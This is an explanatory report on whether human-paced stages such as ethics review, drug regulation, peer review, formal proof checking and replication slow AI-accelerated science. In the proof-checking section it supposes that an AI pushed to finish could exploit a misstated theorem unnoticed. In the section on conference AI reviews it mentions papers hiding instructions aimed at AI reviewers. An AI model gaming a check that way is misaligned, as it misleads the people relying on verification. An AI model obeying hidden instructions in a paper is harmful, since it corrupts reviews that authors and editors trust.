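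Calling a review "expedited" does little if nothing else changes. Twelve of the 16 COVID-19 teams used an expedited procedure, but it did not shorten their reviews. Among other things, the teams blamed how often boards met and boards' unfamiliarity with their kind of research. The American boards in *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* changed how they worked by moving COVID-19 studies to the front of the queue, holding extra meetings or setting up special panels, and having staff check the paperwork beforehand. Moving some studies forward makes others wait longer unless the board also adds capacity.

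One American programme, the Real-Time IRB, had researchers attend the board's meeting and correct their documents there, so that the board could approve the corrected versions the same day. This removed the wait between rounds of review, but the board still asked all its questions. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, reports that the programme cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. Its developers described an overall reduction of 40%, so Pearce's figures may cover only part of the process. The developers also warned that the programme took a lot of staff time.

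### One ethics board for many sites

Timmers and colleagues separate three kinds of central review in Europe and find that it is slow when hospitals repeat the work. Hospitals waited a median of 98 days where one board's approval covered the whole country, compared with 189 days where each hospital's own board then reviewed the entire protocol again.

Even a light second check can cause long delays. In Britain, a national committee approved the study, and then each hospital mainly had to confirm that it could carry it out. The nine hospitals got their final approval after 58, 61, 63, 84, 104, 157, 229, 282 and 535 days. If all of them had been ready on day 58, they would have had an average of 117 more days to enroll patients. All seven French hospitals could start on day 98.

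Repeated review is also expensive. Timmers and colleagues cite an American calculation that the local ethics reviews of one multicentre trial cost $107,544. A local board may know things that a distant one doesn't, such as whether the hospital has enough nurses or which language its patients speak, but the hospital can check these without reviewing the whole study again.

Since 2020, American rules have required most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single ethics board. Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the present system, argues that this has solved the problem of multiple reviews. Pearce disagrees, citing later research which found that the rule often shifted or added work and that hospitals kept reviewing studies another board had approved. Pearce campaigns against ethics delays, and many of the figures in the reply come from trials that had other causes of delay. In one stroke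 trial, the median time from the first submission to a regulator to the opening of a site was 784 days, but that includes contracts and much else. Still, Pearce has the better evidence on the narrower point that naming one responsible board doesn't stop a cautious hospital from checking again.

Countries have tried different ways to avoid repeating ethics reviews. According to *Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions*, six Australian states and territories accept one another's reviews. Canada has arrangements within four provinces, and a national funder is paying for a five-year effort to create a single review for children's studies across provinces.

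### Notification instead of permission in Australia

Australia goes further and lets companies start the first human trials of a drug without waiting for the national regulator to assess them. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the science, the toxicology and the protection of volunteers, the hospital authorises the trial, and the company notifies the regulator before starting.

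The regulator can still inspect a trial or stop it. Companies must report serious unexpected reactions, and some high-risk biological treatments need the regulator's approval in advance. Teslo proposes a similar system for most early trials of conventional drugs in the United States, where a company needs clearance from both an ethics board and the FDA. The ethics boards would need accreditation and more scientific expertise, and new gene therapies would still go to the FDA first.

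Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones. This estimate comes from informal interviews with people in the industry, who benefit from lighter rules, not from measurement. The American waiting period can't explain the whole difference. It lasts 30 days and can overlap with ethics review, so abolishing it would save no time if the ethics board takes five weeks. More of the advantage presumably comes from the smaller file that a company has to prepare in Australia. A fair test would compare the same type of trial in both countries, measuring the time from the decision to run it to the first dose and counting serious harms.

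Under notification, someone other than the regulator still has to judge whether the animal data support the first dose. If American ethics boards took over that job without hiring toxicologists, they would either become slower or miss problems that the FDA now catches.

### Legal time limits in Britain and China

A government can also keep the approval requirement but set a deadline for the decision. Under British rules in force since April 2026, the medicines regulator and an ethics committee review a trial together. They have 30 days to respond and another 10 to decide once the company has answered their questions. These limits exclude the time the company takes to reply, so an approval that meets every deadline can still take more than 40 days.

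Britain's regulator fell far behind its 30-day limit in 2023 and did not clear the backlog until that September, with the limit unchanged throughout. The government later reported that the average time to approve a trial had fallen from 91 days to 41. It credited reforms and AI tools together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Hospitals were still taking most of a year to set up some trials at that point, so faster approval had not removed the longest wait.

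Since 2018, China has let companies begin a trial if the regulator has not objected within 60 working days. The time to get permission for a human trial reportedly fell from 501 days to 87. But the regulator had also roughly quadrupled its staff and cleared some 20,000 waiting applications, so it had the capacity to meet the deadline. In 2025 China added a 30-working-day route for certain innovative drugs, and companies that use it must commit to enrolling their first patient within 12 weeks of approval.

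Treating a regulator's silence as consent protects companies from an idle regulator, but it is dangerous when the regulator is overloaded, because a trial could start before anyone has finished reading the file. The FDA could face this risk if it adopted such a rule now. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency is still short of staff after a mass exodus in 2025.

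### Rolling submission and priority vouchers

The FDA can review finished drugs faster by starting before the application is complete. In its real-time oncology review, which began in 2018, companies submit trial data as they become available. The first 20 approvals came a median of 3.3 months after the full application, compared with the usual six to eight months for priority drugs. Reviewers had already done some of the work by the time the full application arrived, which accounts for part of the difference. Patients still benefit, because that early work used to wait until the company had finished its application.

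In June 2025 the FDA, under Makary, announced a more radical programme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which would decide on selected drugs in one to two months. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 had won approval by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than usual. Rentosertib, the lung drug described earlier, is likely to take 133 months from first search to approval, so saving eight months would shorten that by about 6%.

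The reviewers sometimes missed the timetable when they found a problem. Reuters reported in January 2026 that they had delayed a decision on the diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of serious side effects and a death. They also delayed a decision on bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, because of doubts about the trial data, and the agency then rejected it, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* reports.

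RAPS, however, relayed an Associated Press story in which unnamed officials said that reviewers had been free to skip important steps. Critics also suspected favouritism, because companies could qualify by offering the lower prices President Trump had demanded. The FDA maintained that its usual centres made the final decisions, but Reuters reported that a panel of senior officials decided on approval.

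Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reports that Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until 2025, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". He said a drug takes 7 to 12 years to develop, so a review of some months is not unreasonable. Kate Rawson, a policy editor at the same meeting, thought the useful part was the continuous review, which removed the "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the application. Removing that gap doesn't require reviewers to read faster.

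In November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the voucher programme. The health department denies this, but the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. One cancer drug with a voucher was approved on a timetable that McGovern describes as typical for breakthrough cancer drugs, so the voucher may have done little to speed up its approval.

### AI inside ethics boards and regulators

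Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether two OpenAI models could find the information that an ethics board needs in Japanese research documents. The better model was GPT-4o, whose answers matched the human reading of a study's aims and background in 80% of cases and of its design in 100%, and were similar over repeated runs. An error in one case out of five is acceptable in a summary only if a person will check it against the document. Extracting a study's aims is also much easier than judging whether its risks are acceptable.

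Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan came closer to testing that judgement. They gave four language models seven case studies and asked about vulnerable participants, risks, consent and placebo use. After one question, the models overlooked some of the risks and were weak on whether a placebo was justified. Their answers improved with further questions, but this helps only if the person asking already suspects that something is missing.

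All these models are well behind current ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of what AI could do for a board in late 2026. Researchers would need to repeat the tests with today's systems and real applications, including some with serious flaws.

How a board uses the tool matters as much as the tool's accuracy. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 applications have a serious flaw, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 45 flawed applications and 95 sound ones. A board that reads only these 140 and approves the rest unread cuts its reading by 86% but approves five flawed studies. If it reads all 1,000 applications alongside the AI's comments, it saves much less time but may catch flaws that its members would have missed alone.

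The FDA has gone much further than most ethics boards in using AI. In late 2025 it said that more than 70% of its staff had chosen to use Elsa, its internal language model, and that it was giving staff AI agents for work including pre-approval reviews. When Elsa was launched, RAPS reported FDA Commissioner Marty Makary as saying that one reviewer had told him a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes.

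That is one person's account of one task. Three days are about 1.5% of the working days in a ten-month review. Saving three days on each of twenty consecutive tasks would bring a decision forward by nearly three months, but reviewers divide the work and do much of it at the same time, so most of the saved days may not shorten the review. The share of staff who use Elsa doesn't show whether companies get decisions sooner.

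Checking for errors uses up some of the saved time. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes reports from July 2025 that Elsa had cited studies that don't exist. Makary replied that the tool was optional and would improve. A reviewer can look up a citation in a minute, but finding that a summary has left out a side effect takes far longer because the reviewer has to read the original.

### What does faster review miss?

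The best evidence on speed and safety comes from the FDA's legal deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data and found no significant link in their own analysis. In 2017, Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs and found that those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems of the others. But drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer.

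A short review therefore isn't dangerous in itself. The simplest explanation is that clear applications are approved quickly, while difficult ones are still undecided near the deadline, so reviewers have to settle their doubts in a hurry. If so, a regulator can safely decide easy cases quickly as long as it can miss the deadline on hard ones, as it did with Tzield. The voucher approvals are too few and too recent to test this, since the typical safety problem in Downing's sample appeared about four years after approval.

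There is much less evidence about ethics boards. The American boards that sped up their COVID-19 reviews raised the same types of concern as in ordinary reviews. This is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show that they caught as many problems. Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on American boards in 2011 and found plenty about how boards differ but little about whether they protect participants.

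Individual cases can support arguments for both more review and faster review. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University after inhaling hexamethonium. The ethics board had approved the study, although papers from the 1950s linked the drug to lung damage. The researchers had not asked the FDA for permission, and the agency later said they should have. An FDA review or a better literature search might have saved her, and AI can now do such a search in minutes.

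In London in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody, TGN1412. Both the regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The volunteers received their doses about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug before anyone knew what it did to the first. A longer review would not have helped if the reviewers still didn't ask about the interval. A rule to wait between volunteers could have protected the later ones, and it adds a day or two to a trial.

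### Delay, consent and accountability

Pearce thinks competent adults with a fatal disease should have more say over the risks they take, with independent experts monitoring safety, because delays harm them. Pearce also argues that board members who had the disease themselves would meet more often than once a month.

Robert Steel, a more sympathetic critic than Tsan, shares the frustration but doubts that patients should have to judge technical evidence. He also worries that easy access to an experimental drug outside a trial could harm others by delaying researchers in finding out whether it works. Tsan objects that participants often mistake research for treatment, although in a randomised trial they may receive a placebo.

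Pearce makes a stronger case about how long review takes than about reviewers' authority. A dying patient is easy to mislead about a drug's prospects, so someone without a stake in the trial should read the consent form before the patient does.

### Which decisions need a person's signature

American rules assume that people make the ethical decision. An ethics board needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. A single experienced member can approve certain low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject one. At the FDA, an official signs the approval of a drug, even if software did much of the analysis. Even in the most advanced scenario Hebenstreit and colleagues consider, where AI prepares the documents and predicts what the board will require, people verify the result and give the final approval.

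The reasons for requiring human sign-off are partly to catch errors and partly to keep someone responsible. A volunteer's family can question a board member, and a court can hold an institution to what its officials signed. More data also can't settle whether a one-in-a-thousand risk of serious harm is acceptable for healthy students who need the money. But a signature from someone who hasn't read the file only identifies who to blame and doesn't protect volunteers, and people tend to stop checking a tool after seeing it give the right answer a hundred times.

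A human can sign off on every application without causing long waits. Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours on each application and can handle five a week. At 95% of capacity, the queue formula gives an average wait of 19 handling times, or 19 working days. If AI prepares the files so well that a careful check takes one hour, the reviewer can handle 40 a week. Even if applications rise until the reviewer is again 95% busy, the average wait is 19 hours, or about two and a half working days. This assumes the reviewer may sign on any day. If the decision has to go to a monthly meeting, the application still waits about two weeks on average for the next one.

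## Can peer review and the checking of results keep up with AI?

Like ethics review, peer review can hold up a project for months even though it takes each reviewer only a few hours. At most journals, an editor reads the manuscript, looks for two or three experts willing to judge it, and uses their reports to decide whether to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. The overview *The Peer Review Process* gives an average of six hours per review. The whole process takes 12 to 14 weeks in medicine and the natural sciences, and 25 weeks or more in economics.

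### Where the weeks go

The 17-week figure that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite probably comes from *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017), which analysed authors' reports of how journals had handled their manuscripts. Authors waited an average of 13 weeks for the first response alone, with averages of eight or nine weeks in medicine and 16 to 18 in mathematics, computer science and economics. The first response took 12 weeks for manuscripts that journals later accepted and 16 for those they rejected, so a rejected author waits nearly four months before trying a second journal.

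Reviewers surveyed in *Scientific sinkhole* spent about four hours on a first review and two on a revised version. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020.

*Behind the Scenes at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science* is an eye-research journal's own breakdown of how long manuscripts wait for a decision. In 2021, manuscripts sent to referees got a first decision after 38 days on average, while a typical referee returned a report in about 16. The other three weeks presumably went on editors' own assessments, the search for referees and the wait for the slowest one.

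Faster writing would save only a few hours of those 38 days, but replacing the referees with an AI could save well over 16 days, because editors would no longer have to find willing referees. To get the larger saving, editors would have to trust the AI's judgement enough to do without a person's.

Submissions to the journal rose by 26% between 2021 and 2024, but the average wait rose by only three days. The queue formula predicts a much larger increase for a reviewer near full capacity. The difference is probably because an editor with more manuscripts can invite more referees, which stops working once every journal in the field is inviting the same people.

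### More papers than referees

Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, describes two large studies of AI use and scientists' output. In a study of 41 million papers, scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as those who didn't. In a study of two million preprints, using a language model was associated with posting up to 60% more manuscripts. Neither figure shows how much of the difference AI caused, since productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools.

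The preprint study also found that among papers written with a language model, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published, whereas in the past complex writing had gone with a higher chance of publication. Editors can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work, so they have to read more closely.

Computer science shows the growth most clearly. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers. The table includes figures from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theory conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) provides those for AAAI, a general AI conference. ICLR is another machine-learning conference.

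| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 | 3 times in one year |
| ICML | 6,538 for 2023 | 24,661 for 2026 | 3.8 times in three years |
| AAAI | about 15,000 for 2025 | more than 30,000 for 2026 | 2 times in one year |
| STOC | about 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 | 2.1 times in one year |

AI accounts for only part of the growth in machine-learning research. ICLR's organisers say much of it came before AI tools could contribute much to a paper.

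A conference has to decide by a fixed date, so extra papers reduce the attention each one gets rather than lengthening the wait. Submissions to STOC were due on November 2, 2026, and decisions are due on February 1, 2027. The committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews, 800 papers would mean 24 reviews per member, or about two a week until the decision date, and 1,665 papers would mean 50, or nearly four a week. Members can pass some reviews to outside reviewers, but they also have their own papers to write.

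AAAI coped by nearly tripling its committee to more than 28,000 people. The number of papers per member fell, but Biswas and colleagues warn that such growth draws in less experienced reviewers. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers already do much of this work without pay.

Many conferences, including ICML, require qualified authors to review. When submissions grow because more people are writing papers, the number of reviewers keeps pace. But if AI lets the same authors write twice as many papers, each of them has to review twice as many.

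### STOC's experiment

STOC's organisers were worried about researchers' understanding as well as volume. In their explanation of the 2027 rules, they write that AI now makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. People who submit such papers can't answer questions about them at a conference meant partly to help researchers learn from one another.

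Under the new rules, a person may author at most five submissions. Authors must be human, give their names and post the paper publicly before the deadline. Public posting discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers put a paper into a language model without breaking confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers remain responsible for their judgement.

Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the result. According to the STOC video instructions, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule moves work from reviewers to authors, since making a video takes much longer than watching the first five minutes. The video tests whether an author can explain the proof, not whether the proof is right, and a determined author could rehearse an explanation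 that an AI wrote.

The limit of five submissions per author did not keep the total low. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list showed 1,665 just after the deadline. The final number may be smaller, because papers without a video by November 16 counted as withdrawn. The limit also does not restrict how many authors can submit.

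ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. A stricter rule lets each author submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. Such papers made up about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions. The organisers rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members, though they say many were excellent. The rule therefore saves reviewers' time on average, but some newcomers with two good papers will have to hold one back for another conference.

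### How good are AI reviewers?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own referees wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI systems, which could also open the papers' code and search the web, wrote the rest. A specialist judged whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

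| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated person on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst-rated person on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI systems made more mistakes than the best referee, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best referee by more than chance would explain, and the other two systems roughly matched the referee.

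The comparison may overstate the AI systems' ability. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people averaged nearly nine. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out the trivial ones, which raises the average quality of the criticisms, though Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap. All 82 papers had also been published, so the study can't show whether an AI would recognise a paper that deserved rejection. On the other hand, all three systems are much less capable than those of late 2026.

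The most common complaint was that the AI lacked knowledge of a field's normal practices. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, although teams at the CERN laboratory routinely keep those details internal. The systems also made excessive requests and sometimes listed material as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a paper on air pollution for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text correcting it.

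The AI reviewers were best at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and comparing a paper with its code. One specialist was impressed that an AI had read the code, which the specialist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long.

### Why three AIs are not three referees

Editors ask several reviewers to read a paper because each notices different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers and 21% of pairs from two AI systems.

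These are shares of all possible pairs, which makes short lists look more alike. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81, or 11%. Since the AI systems wrote shorter lists, the sevenfold gap overstates how much more they repeat one another.

A second measure avoids most of this problem. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human referee had made, about as many as a second human referee did. If three AI systems each had an independent 27% chance of raising any given point, together they would raise

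1 − (1 − 0.27)³ = 61%

In fact they raised 46%. Some of the shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some points are harder to notice than others, but the rest arises because the AI systems make the same points. Replacing all three referees with AI therefore loses a good deal of variety, while replacing only one loses little and adds new criticisms, since 26% of the AI systems' criticisms had no equivalent among those made by people.

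Reviewers' shared blind spots matter most for serious errors. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and they miss it independently, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they always miss the same flaws, all three will miss it in 20% of cases, and the second and third reviews won't improve the chance of catching it.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports the same tendency in reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026. The reviews that a detector classed as AI-written were more alike than the human ones in all 21 subject areas, though the difference was tiny in some. Authors can make the problem worse by running a popular model on their draft and fixing whatever it flags. A reviewer who then uses the same model will find little to report, even if other flaws remain.

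### Conferences that have used AI reviews

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave every paper that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review. The AI system wrote all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It checked each paper in stages, ran code to test the mathematics, searched for earlier work and then criticised its own draft review. It gave no score, and every paper still had human reviewers.

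In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest lead was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated it worse for dwelling on minor issues and making technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People with stronger opinions may have been more likely to respond.

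None of this sped up the conference's decisions. Reviewing ran from August to November because the AI reviews were added to the human ones and the committee still had to read and discuss the papers.

ICML tested a more limited use of AI in 2026. Its organisers randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that about 27% of papers were accepted under each policy, and that reviewers who could use AI wrote reviews 5.5 to 7% longer. Because reviewers often broke the rules, these results compare the policies rather than actual AI use. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted doing something it prohibited. The organisers caught several hundred reviews that broke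 the rules by hiding instructions to AI systems in the papers.

A rule requiring independent human reviews doesn't guarantee that a conference gets them. The conference can at least help reviewers who want to do the work properly. At ICLR in 2025, 27% of reviewers who got automated feedback on their reviews revised them, and judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

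AI may save more time before anyone submits a paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors comments that reviewers never see. ICLR (2026) reports that 35% of responding ICML authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said they had run new experiments because of it. These figures cover only authors who chose to use the tool and to reply. Still, an author who fixes a gap before submitting may avoid a rejection and the months that a second submission would take.

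### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can remove most human checking of correctness. They, or an AI, write the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel then checks every step in the same way, whether a famous mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

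Formal proofs used to take far too long to write for everyday use. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A team of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, and the project finished in 2014.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The following month Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof runs to about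 15,000 pages. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Human checking had been slow and sometimes unreliable for both theorems. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, a referee's questions exposed a serious gap within months, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it in September 1994. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the faulty step at once, although finding the repair might have taken just as long. Mathematicians declared the classification of finite simple groups complete in the early 1980s, but one large part remained unproved until 2004.

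Suppose a referee needs 30 hours to check a long proof and three more to judge whether the result is worth publishing. If a machine checked the proof, the referee's work would fall from 33 hours to three, so the same referees could handle 11 times as many papers. Authors would get decisions sooner if this shortened referees' backlogs, but not if each paper still waited for a quarterly editorial meeting.

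### What the kernel leaves to people

A proof assistant's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what its authors intended. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2.

Small slips in stating a theorem can change what it means. Without the word "positive", Fermat's Last Theorem would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and so could not be proved. Slips that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. In Lean's counting numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something else. Any claim about "every even prime above 2" is true because there are no such numbers. An AI pushed to deliver a finished proof could exploit such a mistake without anyone noticing.

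The statement of the classification is harder to read because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. An expert has to check those definitions carefully, but that is far less work than checking 15,000 pages of proof.

AI can also look for errors in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose rather than a formal language. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. They told a model to review the proof, attack its own findings and then refine them. The model found that the paper's definition required a property to hold always, but the construction achieved it only almost always, a fatal flaw that human readers had at first missed. A proof may still be wrong even when such a review finds no errors.

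Referees also judge significance, which ICLR's organisers call entirely subjective. Among the 45 scientists, two specialists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on how significant it was only 60% of the time. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers independently, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

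An AI could easily be more consistent than that, but the main reason to keep people in this role is that researchers in a field decide together which questions they want answered. Predicting their past choices doesn't establish whether they should change their minds. ICLR's organisers add that research "ultimately serves human understanding".

How much that slows progress depends on how the result is used. An engineer can run a faster algorithm as soon as a kernel has checked it, even if nobody understands why it works. A mathematician who wants to apply the idea to another problem has to learn it first, and people don't learn ideas faster when there are more proofs. All eight researchers in the Vienna survey had a similar worry about absorbing new tools. People would need to learn fewer of these ideas if AI systems also did the follow-up work.

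### Could experiments have an equivalent?

An experimental result can be fully checked only by repeating the experiment, whereas a formal proof contains everything needed to check it. Papers often leave out details needed to repeat their experiments. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but its team could not plan any of them from the published description without asking the original authors. By the time the project ended in 2021, the team had repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers.

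The easiest partial check is to rerun a paper's code on its data. AI agents could do this for nearly every paper that supplies both, and about three quarters of the 82 *Nature*-family papers came with code. Rerunning the code would catch mistakes in the analysis, but not a contaminated sample or invented data.

Robotic laboratories could make experiments easier to repeat, because a robot needs every step written down. Another laboratory with similar machines can then run the same instructions. The best candidates are fields with short experiments, standard materials and outcomes that an instrument can measure, such as yeast genetics, thin films, many chemical reactions and drug tests on cells. In the cell-free protein project with GPT-5, each test needed about 20 hours of incubation, so a second laboratory with the reagents at hand could check the best recipes in a few days.

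Suppose AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each experiment detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly supports 5% of the false ones. The first round then yields 80 true results and 45 false ones, so 36% of the apparent discoveries are wrong. If robots repeat those 125 experiments, 64 true results and about two false ones pass again, and the share of wrong results falls to 3%. This requires 125 more experiments, and 16 true results fail the second time.

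This calculation assumes that the two experiments go wrong independently, but a robot that repeats a flawed design exactly will repeat the flaw. In the GPT-5 project, a second run in the same tiny wells would have confirmed yields that didn't hold in larger tubes. Replication by robots therefore needs to vary the suppliers, instruments or methods deliberately, just as a panel needs different reviewers. Unlike a machine-checked proof, replication also leaves a person to judge whether the experiment tested the right thing.

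Replication is slow when the biology is slow. Repeating a study of ageing in mice takes another two to three years, however well the robots work. A second laboratory could start at the same time as the first, as drug companies do when they run two Phase III trials side by side. But nobody would yet know which results were worth repeating, so in the example above, the laboratories would have to repeat all 1,000 experiments instead of 125, at eight times the cost.

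## Does AI research itself have human-paced stages?

AI research needs no mice, patients or growing cells. Researchers change a program, run it on computers and read the score. Anyone with the same code and chips can repeat the experiment straight away. If a stage is still slow, the delay must come from people or machines. Ordinary software development is a useful first case because it involves similar work and leaves detailed records.

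### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

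| What the study counted | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to check) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

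Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, a stronger bottleneck than the 0.5 in Benjamin Jones's main example. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to θ = −3 in Jones's formula. If code and the human work that follows it counted equally, unlimited code would multiply output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, compared with 2 at an elasticity of 0.5.

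Releases are a crude measure of output, though. A team that publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year whether each contains three new features or nine, so the 30% probably understates the gain in useful software. The study also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in three of them, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code in an AI laboratory.

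### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 over ten months. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed stayed flat.

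The developers do not seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But AI was not responsible for the whole increase in output. He and colleagues compared developers who took up AI with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain was 46%. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive developers may simply use AI more. The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022. In older projects it was only 12%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

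A flat reversal rate is good news, but it mostly counts changes that visibly broke something. It doesn't measure whether the code will be hard to maintain or whether customers wanted the changes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In AI research, code is only a means to a better model, so how fast models improve is a more direct measure of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated that rate at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague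 without that conflict checked their work.

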